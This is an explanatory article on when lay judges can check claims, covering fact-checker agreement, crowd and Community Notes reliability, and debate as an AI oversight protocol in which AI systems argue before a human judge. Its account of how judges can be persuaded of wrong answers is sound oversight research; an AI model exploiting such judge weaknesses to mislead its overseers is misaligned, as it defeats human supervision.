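# What makes a claim checkable by a non-expert judge

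## What it means for a non-expert to check a claim

A claim is checkable by a non-expert if someone without training in its subject can judge it from evidence or reasoning they can assess. This matters wherever lay people decide things that specialists know more about. Jurors hear expert witnesses, voters read official figures, and AI developers pay people to rate answers they could not have written themselves. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem about testimony, psychologists as one about reasoning and confidence, and journalists as part of their daily work. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have also worked on it, because some proposals for supervising very capable AI systems end with a person judging one small claim.

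A *lay judge* is someone who must give a verdict on a claim without training in its subject. The judge can *check* the claim, by reaching a verdict from evidence or reasoning they can assess, or *defer*, by accepting the claim because of who makes it or how many experts hold it. For example, a diner can check a restaurant bill by adding it up or defer by paying what the waiter asks. Deferring is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything.

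### Statements a novice can assess

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how lay people should choose between rival specialists, divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the specialism, and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside it, and a novice may be able to find out whether they are true. For example, if an engineer tells a court that a bridge closed on a Tuesday and that its steel had passed its fatigue limit, the first statement is exoteric and the second is esoteric. Goldman adds that a statement can be esoteric either because the novice does not understand the words or because the novice understands them but cannot tell whether the statement is true.

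Arguments are harder for a novice to check than single statements. The novice usually lacks some of the expert's premises, cannot easily judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and does not know most of the facts that would undercut the argument. The last problem is probably the worst, because nothing in the argument reveals the missing facts. A novice can find every sentence plausible without knowing how a rival expert would reply.

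A novice who does see that the premises are true, and that they support the conclusion, has what Goldman calls direct justification. That is checking. Goldman contrasts it with a judge who watches two experts argue, notices that one of them always has an answer and the other never does, and infers that the better performer knows more and is therefore probably right. This judge has listened to the whole argument and is still deferring, since the inference concerns the speakers and not the subject. (Goldman's other cues for choosing between experts, such as track records and conflicts of interest, guide deference too.)

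Whether a statement is esoteric depends on the judge's situation. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In the year 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true or take an astronomer's word for it. On the day itself, anyone on the street in Santa Fe can check by looking up, without knowing any more astronomy. The statement's meaning hasn't changed, but the judge can now see the evidence. So it makes little sense to call a claim checkable without saying by whom, when and with what access.

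Goldman also gives a more everyday example. The owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know which repair will fix it, but can tell whether it runs after the technician leaves. Goldman adds in brackets that the repaired system should recover faster than untreated ones do. This condition is important because patients, unlike air conditioners, often recover without treatment. A patient who feels better a week after starting a pill has therefore observed the recovery but not what the pill contributed to it.

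Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, calls checking an extremely unpromising route when experts disagree, because a lay person would first need much of the experts' training to settle the dispute on its merits. This seems right for whole questions, such as Levy's examples of whether to take a vaccine booster and whether to buy a beachfront house despite predictions of sea-level rise, which nobody can settle just by looking. But each of these questions contains many smaller claims, some of which are exoteric, meaning that a non-expert can check them. Levy also allows, in a footnote, that judging between two finished answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch. The case for lay checking rests largely on that concession and on how finely one can divide the question.

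The evidence suggests that lay judges often cannot tell where their competence ends. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an "easiness effect" from earlier experiments with medical texts. When the experimenters replaced technical terms with familiar words, readers agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgement of it more, and felt less need to ask an expert. In the paper's own experiment, with 43 students who already believed that human activity is the main cause of climate change, the effect appeared only for claims that fitted this belief. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025), 179 people watched animated summaries of scientific studies. Those who saw plain-language versions found the studies more credible and felt more able to evaluate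 them, and a video intended to counteract the bias made no difference.

In Goldman's terms, plain wording lets readers understand a statement but gives them no way to assess it, and readers seem to mistake understanding it for being able to assess it. These experiments measured agreement and confidence, not mistakes, so they don't show how often such readers end up with a false belief. They are still a reason not to treat a judge's feeling of having understood a claim as a check of that claim.

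### The three parts of a check

To check a claim, a judge has to determine exactly what it says, get the relevant evidence, and decide from that evidence whether the claim is true.

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) draws on ethnographies and interview studies to describe a nine-stage routine that professional fact-checkers follow in newsrooms, from monitoring public speech to correcting published verdicts. The check itself takes place in the middle stages, called construct, gather and adjudicate. Software follows this routine only in part. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the automated task into detecting claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification, with no separate stage for putting the claim into checkable form.

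Fixing what a claim says takes more than replacing "it" and "last year" with a name and a date. "Injuries in the city fell in 2025" can stand on its own, but it doesn't specify which injuries count, which roads are included, or which period 2025 is compared with. Two honest judges can therefore look at the same records and reach opposite verdicts because they are checking different claims. Kekatos and colleagues likewise note that a claim can stand on its own and still leave its population, interval or measure unclear. They reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specified how to write a claim in checkable form.

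To reach the evidence, a judge may have to open a document or wait until 2130, but seldom compares the claim with the world directly. In an ethnography of American fact-checking organisations, on which Kekatos and colleagues rely, Graves found that checkers reconcile a claim with a web of sources they already accept. A judge who checks a claim this way doesn't have to trust the person who makes it, but still has to trust others, and how much varies greatly between claims.

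Checking a claim takes more than finding the evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by making the evidence very easy for an AI fact-checking system to find. A single search retrieved everything that human annotators had relied on for 226 of 228 claims. The system still reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims that had a definite answer, though it had retrieved the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the language model gave no definite verdict. In the other 18 it gave one, but the software's consistency rules overturned it. When the system had to search the full source collections instead, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, so finding the evidence matters too. These errors come from one small model and the rules around it, and people may well go wrong at other steps. But they show why an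 overall accuracy score is not enough to identify which part of a check failed.

A sound check can also prove very little. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, imagine an organiser who wants to know whether an AI-written conference schedule is free of conflicts. The organiser picks one requirement at random, for example that a certain speaker is not in two rooms at once, and compares the entries with fixed records. This doesn't require trusting the AI system. But if the schedule violates one of 100 requirements, a single random check has only a 1% chance of finding the violation, so the schedule must pass many such checks before the organiser has strong evidence that it is free of conflicts. Zhang and colleagues add that a check can be easy for a computer and hard for a person. Both can easily compare two entries, but a person may lack the attention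 or knowledge to follow a long proof in one pass.

### The speed-limit example

The following example is invented and recurs in later sections. At a council meeting, a resident makes five claims in one sentence: "The city's report says the lower speed limit cut injuries by 18%, so it should be extended." The report lists 400 injuries in the year before the change and 328 in the year after.

| Claim | Evidence to reach | Step to a verdict |
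|---|---|---|
| What the report says: it states that the lower limit cut injuries by 18% | The text of the report | Compare the wording |
| Arithmetic: going from 400 to 328 is a fall of 18% | The two numbers | 400 − 328 = 72, and 72 ÷ 400 = 0.18 |
| Comparison year: the year with 400 injuries is a fair starting point | Counts for several earlier years | Decide whether 400 was typical |
| Cause: the lower limit produced the fall | Injuries on similar roads that kept the old limit, and other changes in the same period | Estimate what would have happened without the new limit |
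| Recommendation: the city should extend the limit | Likely effects on other roads, including longer journeys and the cost of enforcement | Weigh fewer injuries against those costs |

Anyone with the report open can check what it says without having an opinion about traffic. If it says "injuries fell by 18% after the limit changed", then the resident added the claim about cause by using the word "cut". The arithmetic is even easier to check, since a drop from 400 to 328 is 18%. The counts themselves are harder to check because they rest on police or hospital records that the lay judge will almost certainly take on trust.

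Checking the choice of comparison year takes more than arithmetic. If the city had started from a year with 350 injuries, the same 328 would have been a fall of about 6%. To object to the 400, a judge has to think of asking for the earlier years and know that such counts go up and down by themselves. Goldman's brackets apply again to the claim about cause, because nobody has observed the same city in the same year without the new limit. Two residents could agree on every figure and still disagree about the recommendation, because they differ over how many minutes of extra driving it is worth to prevent one injury.

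Some of the five claims can also be false while others are true. The resident may have misquoted the report even though the limit worked, or the arithmetic may be correct even though the weather caused the fall. A judge who has to call the whole sentence true or false has no good way to report this. After checking the percentage and finding it correct, the judge may well become more confident in the claim about the cause and in the recommendation.

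### Oversight protocols and the idea of debate

An *oversight protocol* is a procedure for supervising AI work that is too hard for people to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains the need for one by ranking tasks. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image. They cannot do others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For the hardest tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for a human judge to notice without help. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example, an AI agent that carries out an entire social-science project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then choose the most surprising one to analyse. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to evaluate directly.

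*Debate* is an oversight protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The standard illustration is a choice of holiday, which appears in both the 2018 paper and OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018). One system, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of dispute instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and each reply should narrow the question. Irving and colleagues give a tidier example, counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below a million and how many of those lie below half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in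 the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree only about whether one number is prime, which the judge can test.

A protocol's *end point* is the claim at which it stops dividing the question and asks a person for a verdict. For Irving and colleagues, the debate ends only when one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. They don't rely on the judge's own sense of readiness because the judge may feel sure too early. On hearing "Bali", the judge may think the matter obvious, having forgotten about the passport, and may then switch to Alaska because they don't know about the expedited service. Given the easiness effect, this rule is a sensible precaution, but it makes the end point depend on what persuades the judge, and a judge with a firm false belief may be impossible to persuade. Irving and colleagues list that danger among their reasons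 to worry, and treat whether human judges are good enough as an empirical question. Researchers have since run debates before human judges, most recently in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In the speed-limit case, two debaters who disagreed about the percentage could stop almost at once, at 72 divided by 400. If they disagreed about the cause, it is much less clear which claim they could stop at.

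## How lay reliability is measured, for one judge and for many

Anyone using a protocol that ends with a person's verdict needs to estimate how often such verdicts are right. The most direct measure is *accuracy*, the share of claims on which a judge's verdict matches the *ground truth*, the answer that a study treats as correct. Accuracy can overstate a judge's ability when most of the claims are of one kind. If 90 of 100 claims are true and a careless judge accepts all of them, the judge is right 90% of the time but misses all 10 false claims.

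It therefore helps to count *false acceptances* (false claims the judge accepts) separately from *false rejections* (true claims the judge rejects). The careless judge accepts all ten false claims, for a false acceptance rate of 100%, and rejects none of the 90 true ones. How much each error matters depends on how the judgments are used. If a hospital acts on every dosage a judge accepts, one false acceptance may do more harm than 20 false rejections, which only require someone to take a second look.

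All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answers. That is true for the arithmetic in the speed-limit example, but in most studies of lay judges the ground truth is itself a judgment, usually made by professional fact-checkers. The reported accuracy therefore measures the lay judges' agreement with professionals, and how high it can go depends on how much the professionals agree with each other.

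### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Agreement* is how often judges give the same verdict. Two judges who pass nearly everything will often agree by luck, so researchers usually correct for chance. For two judges the standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their own pass rate but handed out the verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two judges give these verdicts on 100 claims:

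| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| First judge passes | 80 | 8 |
| First judge fails | 7 | 5 |

The two judges agree on 85 of 100 claims, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first judge passes 88 claims and the second passes 87. By chance, both would pass a claim with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656 and both would fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156, so chance agreement is 0.7812. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7812) ÷ (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31.

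Kappa is low here because the judges disagree about which claims to fail. Of the 20 claims that at least one judge failed, both failed only five. If their 85 agreements had been 43 passes and 42 fails, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.70. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of claims as well as on the judges, so comparing kappas from studies with different mixes is risky.

Real data often show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa as the table. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators independently decided whether an existing correction applied to a new social media post. They agreed on 74.2% of 186 pairs, but kappa was only 0.30, because both said "applicable" most of the time. About a quarter of their 48 disagreements came from reading or attention errors, such as missing a keyword. In many of the others, they differed over what the post was claiming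 or whether it made a factual claim. Kruger, Howe and Saletta (2026), in *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment*, report a similar gap for trained volunteers who classified posts during the 2025 Australian election. In a sample of 30 posts, 24 of which the volunteers had called false, their verdicts matched an independent assessor's in 81% of cases, with a kappa of 0.42.

Kappa is also limited in a more basic way, because it uses only the judges' verdicts and not whether the claims are true. Suppose 12 of the 80 claims both judges passed are false, and both judges missed this because they relied on the same outdated table. Agreement is still 85% and kappa is still 0.31. Two judges could get every claim wrong and still have a kappa of 1.

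Agreement can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, asked paid online workers in the US to rate 120 political claims. Half of the workers could open full webpages as evidence, and the other half could open AI-written summaries of the same pages. The workers with summaries agreed with each other significantly more, but only 31% of the ratings in each group matched the professional rating. Perhaps the summaries left out details that readers would have disagreed about, including some that mattered.

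### How far professional fact-checkers agree

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compares two American outlets, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. PolitiFact rates statements on six levels from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the *Post* gives misleading ones between one and four "Pinocchios". Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both outlets. On those, they agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less about statements in the middle, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". In the abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim reports an overall kappa of 0.52 and describes it as much lower than social scientists accept when they code data.

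Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) seem to have found the opposite in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between 2016 and 2022, and reported only one real conflict, over a politician's remark that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and face deportation. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to include any American.

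The two results are closer than they look. Before any adjustment, Snopes and PolitiFact had given identical ratings to 521 of the 749 claims, or 69.6%. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed, and were left with only one conflict. In 98 pairs the outlets used different rating scales, in 59 they focused on different aspects of the claim, and in 57 the claims were similar but not the same. In the remaining 13, Snopes had found the claim unproven but PolitiFact was able to rate it.

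Some of these adjustments are clearly right. Snopes rated it true that five people died during the Capitol riot, and PolitiFact rated it false that only one did, so the two agree. The differences in focus are harder to dismiss. Snopes gave "False" to the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. PolitiFact gave a nearly identical claim "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. Both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009. They agreed on the facts but gave different verdicts, and a study uses the verdict as its ground truth.

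Agreement also depends on which claims are compared. Lee and colleagues report in an appendix that Lim's published sample contained 77 overlapping claims, all by candidates in the 2016 presidential campaign. Lim suspects that politicians often choose ambiguous words on purpose. Snopes also covers rumours, many of which are simply false. Most of the verdicts that Lee and colleagues collected were "False" or "Mostly False", so two outlets would often agree by chance, and the 69.6% isn't corrected for that. The outlets also don't always work independently. In one of the 13 timing cases, PolitiFact published its verdict three days after Snopes and cited the Snopes article.

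Scoring can exaggerate disagreement too. Lim's draft said that 14 of 70 claims received completely opposite ratings. The journalism institute Poynter (2017) pointed out that Lim got this number by collapsing a five-point scale into two halves, so that neighbouring ratings on either side of the middle counted as opposites. No claim had received the top rating from one outlet and the bottom rating from the other.

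*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how the two outlets that Lim had studied, PolitiFact and the *Post*, rated Donald Trump's statements as president. Their ratings of how deceptive a statement was correlated at only 0.45. For statements that PolitiFact called half true, the number of Pinocchios the *Post* gave looked almost random. But of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims. That database leaves out statements that the *Post* judged true, so the comparison cannot detect statements that PolitiFact called false and the *Post* accepted.

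Professionals therefore seem to nearly always agree on whether a claim is plainly true or plainly false, but much less often on how misleading it is. A study that scores lay judges on a six-level scale gives them a task on which professionals also disagree.

### Single lay judges on medical claims

Medical claims can be used to test whether training in the subject makes judges more consistent. *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) uses claims from tweets, such as the claim that a certain drug treats a certain condition. Raters searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, and decided whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it, or could not be found. Nine raters who were master's students in computational linguistics and ten with a background in medicine or biomedicine all judged the same ten claims.

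The average kappa was 0.24 between two lay raters and 0.22 between two biomedical raters, so training brought no visible gain in consistency. Training may still have helped raters find evidence. The two groups' majority verdicts matched on eight of the ten claims, but on the other two, most biomedical raters found supporting evidence while most lay raters found nothing they could use. Lay raters were also more likely to cite the same article for opposite verdicts, which suggests that some of them misread it. Because there were only ten claims and the lay raters were students, these results are weak evidence about the general public. They also measure only agreement, since nobody had established which verdicts were correct.

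The experiment also shows that judges can reach the same verdict through quite different checks. Two experienced annotators on the research team agreed perfectly on a test batch of ten claims. When both found support for a claim, they relied on the same article only 29% of the time. Their agreement is more reassuring if the articles are independent studies that point the same way than if each annotator stopped at the first article that seemed to fit.

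Individual raters in each group agreed poorly, but the kappa between the two groups' majority verdicts was 0.65. Much of the disagreement between individuals was probably noise, which voting can remove.

### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose five judges are each right on 80% of claims and make their errors independently, so that one judge's mistake on a claim makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

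- all five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328
- exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make exactly the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, and adding more judges who make those errors doesn't change this.

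Most panels probably lie somewhere in between. In the speed-limit example, five residents may all read the city's report, confirm the 18% fall, and conclude that the lower limit caused it, because none of them thinks of asking whether the year with 400 injuries was unusual. Suppose that one claim in ten fools everybody in this way and that the judges' other errors are independent. Each judge can still be right 80% of the time, but the majority now does worse than the independent panel:

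| How the judges' errors are related | Five judges | Eleven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 99% |
| One claim in ten fools everybody, other errors independent | 89% | 90% |
| Identical | 80% | 80% |

The middle row cannot rise above 90%. Adding judges does not remove a *systematic error*, which is an error that most judges make in the same direction. The same limit applies to a panel of people who judge one AI debate, since they all hear the same arguments. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If five independent judges are each right only 40% of the time on some kind of claim, their majority is right 32% of the time.

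A high rate of agreement does not show whether judges are right, because judges who all make the same mistake agree just as much as judges who are all right. To find out, a researcher has to compare their answers with a ground truth and count how often they are wrong together. Agreement may also be higher if judges can see one another's answers. Kruger and colleagues report that volunteers who rated the same post chose its most common category 64.7% of the time on average, but warn that this may overstate independent agreement because volunteers could look at other people's classifications before giving their own.

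### Two crowd experiments with opposite conclusions

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested crowds on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had selected for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. Each of the 1,128 American lay participants read only the headline and opening lines of 20 articles, though half the participants also saw the publisher's name. Allen and colleagues averaged the lay ratings, giving Democrats and Republicans equal weight.

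The professionals' agreement with each other, which serves as the baseline, was modest. All three chose the same label, out of "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell", for 49.3% of the articles, and all three differed on 8.7%. These figures imply that two checkers gave the same label about 63% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two judges, was 0.38. The checkers' more detailed accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 (0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones). Allen and colleagues had discussed early disagreements with the checkers and found them reasoned rather than careless.

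A crowd of eight people who knew the publisher reached a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average rating, which is not significantly below 0.62. Without the publisher's name, a crowd needed twelve people to do as well. With 26 people and the publisher's name, the crowd rated a randomly chosen true article higher than a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time. Crowds did better on articts where the professionals had been unanimous. Individuals were much less reliable than these averages, and Allen and colleagues warn that participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

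William Godel and colleagues at New York University published a less encouraging result the same year. *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary from the university's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), describes 12,883 lay ratings of 135 articles, with about 90 lay people and six professionals per article. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), by two members of the team, compares their design with that of Allen and colleagues. Crowds that took the most common answer were right less than 63% of the time, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. A single professional matched the most common verdict of the other professionals 72.8% of the time. The best machine-learning methods for combining lay ratings reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for professionals on the same articles.

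| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality outlets, many of them months or years old | Popular articles from low-quality outlets, rated within 72 hours of publication |
| What lay people read | Headline and opening lines | Full article |
| Crowd's verdict | Average of detailed ratings | Most common answer, or a machine-learning model |
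| Professional baseline | One checker compared with another | One checker compared with the most common verdict of the others |

Sanderson and Tucker think the choice of articles could explain much of the gap, since people in their unpublished work were considerably better at judging news from mainstream outlets. Timing probably matters too. When an article is months old, participants may already know how the story turned out, and in the first three days after publication, often nobody has published a fact-check.

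The baselines also differ in a way that favours the crowds in the earlier experiment. Allen and colleagues correlated the crowd's ratings with the average of three checkers, but their baseline was the correlation between individual checkers. An average is easier to match than one person's rating because individual quirks partly cancel. A second panel of four journalists also rated the same articles, and the two professional panels' averages had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for a lay crowd of 22 people. This suggests that a crowd can replace one professional fact-checker but not a panel of them.

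These crowds also may not have been checking anything. People who spend about 36 seconds on a headline and its opening lines do not look at evidence. They judge whether the story sounds plausible, with some help from the publisher's reputation. Combined across many people, these judgments predict a professional's conclusion well, but they should work less well against a falsehood written to sound plausible. Sanderson and Tucker make a similar point about the classic wisdom-of-crowds story, in which fairgoers guess the weight of an ox that has no reason to deceive them.

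In Roitero and colleagues' experiment, workers could consult evidence, and five of them rated each claim on PolitiFact's six levels, where random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Among workers who could open full webpages, individual ratings matched PolitiFact's 31% of the time, and the most common of the five ratings for each claim matched 42% of the time. Individual ratings were more often too generous (237 of 600) than too harsh (176).

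The published counts also show that voting reduced errors on claims that PolitiFact had rated "False" or "Pants on Fire". Of the individual ratings for these claims, 36% were "Half True" or better, compared with 23% (9 of 40 claims) when the most common answer was used. For "Mostly False" claims, the figures were 51% and 50%. This is expected, because when individuals are wrong about half the time, a majority of them will be too. With 20 claims at each level, the percentages are rough, but "Mostly False" is also one of the ratings on which professionals agree least.

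These workers were probably not very independent, since more than 85% opened at most the first link in the list of evidence for each claim. A misleading first page could therefore mislead all five. Practice may help somewhat, since judgements improved over time in a series of crowd studies reported in *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023).

### Community Notes and agreement across camps

The largest working system of lay fact-checking is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X then uses a *bridging algorithm*, which favours notes that people with different views agree are helpful. It doesn't use a majority vote because that would let a large political camp publish whatever it liked. Meta introduced a similar system when it dropped professional fact-checkers in 2025.

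The algorithm fits a statistical model to all the ratings. Using the terms of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), one can write the model roughly as:

predicted rating = constant + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The positions are numbers on a single line, which in practice often resembles the political left-right spectrum. For a note at +0.4, the last term raises the predicted rating from a rater at +1 by 0.4 and lowers the predicted rating from a rater at −1 by the same amount. When only one camp likes a note, this term accounts for most of its support and the helpfulness score stays low, but only the helpfulness score can account for support from both camps. *Request a Note* (2025) explains that this score captures how broadly raters find a note useful, while the note's position captures how far it divides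 them. X shows notes with a high enough score to everyone, and the rest stay hidden as "Needs More Ratings" or "Currently Rated Not Helpful".

This guards against correlated errors within one camp, but not against errors that both camps make. It may also miss some divisions, since *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found a second line of disagreement among raters that a model with a single line cannot represent. The paper adds that small language communities may have too few raters for a note to win support from both sides.

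Requiring broad support leads to a high rate of false rejection, in which X fails to show a good note. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never gained enough agreement to appear. The simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* suggest that the method itself causes much of this. When all 2,000 simulated raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm held back only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In a larger simulation with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, it held back more than 40% under every condition. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, adds that even notes that appear may come too late to slow a post's early spread.

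*Fact-check?* (2026) measures both how often notes are written and how often they are displayed, using 19,042 posts that X users had asked Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to verify. Among posts that Grok judged inaccurate, 25.4% received a note disputing or correcting them, and X displayed such a note on 27.5% of those. As a result, only 7.0% of the inaccurate posts had a visible note, compared with 1.6% of the posts Grok judged accurate. The absence of a note is therefore very weak evidence that a post is true. Grok's verdicts are a convenient ground truth, but some may be wrong. Also, 37.4% of the notes displayed on accurate posts addressed framing, context or details without disputing the main claim, so these notes weren't mistakes.

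Notes rated helpful seem fairly reliable. *CommunityFact* (2026) split posts with helpful notes into separate claims, labelled each claim according to its note, and had its own team judge the claims independently. The team's judgments matched the labels on 90.3% of the claims. Some of the mismatches arose because rewriting the post as a claim had slightly changed its meaning, and others because the note and the team had framed a contested legal or historical question differently.

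Some of this reliability may depend on the work of professional fact-checkers. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites earlier research showing that note writers frequently relied on professional fact-checks as sources. In *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, Zhao and Naaman (2023) compared Cofacts, a Taiwanese site where volunteers answer requests for fact-checks, with two professional services. The volunteers were about as accurate as the professionals and often faster, largely because they could reuse articles that professionals had already written. Finding a good source and deferring to it is useful to readers, but it gives little idea of how well the same volunteers would judge a claim that no professional had examined.

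## Recognising a right answer one could not have found

When no professional has examined a claim, someone else can sometimes propose an answer and argue for it, so that a lay judge only has to recognise whether it is right. Levy conceded in passing that recognising a right answer arguably takes less expertise than finding one, and debate between AI systems depends on this being true.

Arithmetic shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find it. To factor 8,051 by trying one prime number after another, a person has to rule out 22 primes before reaching 83. Anyone told that 8,051 is 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Not every claim has such a shortcut, though. If somebody says that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself, a judge using the same method has to try all 24 primes up to 89. Claims that nobody has overlooked anything are often hard to confirm for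 the same reason, since no single observation is enough, although one counterexample would refute them.

### The bat-and-ball puzzle

Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the price of the bat is exactly a dollar higher than that of the ball. The puzzle asks for the price of the ball, and most people answer 10 cents. To find the right answer, call the price of the ball x, so that the bat costs x + 1.00:

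x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10
2x = 0.10
x = 0.05

Anyone who can add can check the answer without algebra. If the ball costs 5 cents, the bat costs a dollar more, $1.05, and the total is $1.10, as the problem requires. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, which is too high.

Yet people who could easily make this check often don't. The blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), on Sex, Drugs and Economics, summarises a large set of experiments on the puzzle that Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick published that year. Only 13% of people in the control group solved the puzzle, and a warning that many people miss it raised this to 23%. A printed hint that 10 cents is not the answer added between 17 and 23 percentage points.

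Many people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong even when they are given the right answer. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reproduces a version with prices 100 times higher, which asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5. Only 31% got it right. When the question stated that the answer was $5 and told people to enter the number 5, 77% did so. Nobody paid the participants for accuracy, and some may have been joking. In an online discussion, Meyer pointed out that 80% of the wrong entries were 10, so most of these people weren't typing at random. Meyer agreed, though, that payment would probably help.

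Meyer and Frederick suggest that people do check their answer, but only roughly, and accept it if it is nearly right. With a 10-cent ball and a $1.00 bat, the prices differ by 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar. If the bat had to cost only 60 cents more than the ball, the same shortcut would give a 50-cent ball and a 60-cent bat. Those prices differ by 10 cents, not 60, so the error is much harder to overlook. As the experimenters reduced the required difference, the share of people who solved the puzzle rose from 14% to 57%. A lay judge may therefore be worst at catching wrong answers that are nearly right.

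Practice does little to fix this. In *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) gave people a series of such puzzles with minimal feedback, and most kept making the same error.

### Four conditions for demonstrability

*Demonstrability* is the degree to which someone who had the wrong answer can recognise the right one once another person has shown and explained it. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986, which Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, summarise:

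1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for reaching the answer.
2. The group has enough information to deduce the answer within that system.
3. At least one member knows the right answer, and is able and willing to demonstrate it.
4. The other members know enough to recognise the right answer when they see it.

The bat-and-ball puzzle meets all four conditions once someone in the group has solved it and is willing to explain. The claim in the speed-limit example that going from 400 injuries to 328 is a fall of 18% also meets them. Residents who have only those two counts lack the information to deduce that the lower limit caused the fall. The recommendation to extend the limit fails a different condition, because there is no agreed system like the rules of arithmetic for deciding how many minutes of driving an injury is worth.

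Few real questions meet all four conditions completely, so Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a scale. A question's place on it affects how many members must have the right answer before the whole group adopts it:

| Type of question | Examples | What usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious once someone explains it | Algebra problems | One member with the right answer ("truth wins") |
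| Has a right answer that is harder to prove | Vocabulary, general knowledge, analogies | Two members with the right answer ("truth-supported wins") |
| Matter of judgement | Mock jury verdicts, attitudes | The larger faction ("majority wins") |

An answer to a vocabulary question probably needs a second supporter because someone who knows a rare word can't prove what it means without a dictionary. The others then judge the answer partly by how many people support it, which is a mild form of deference.

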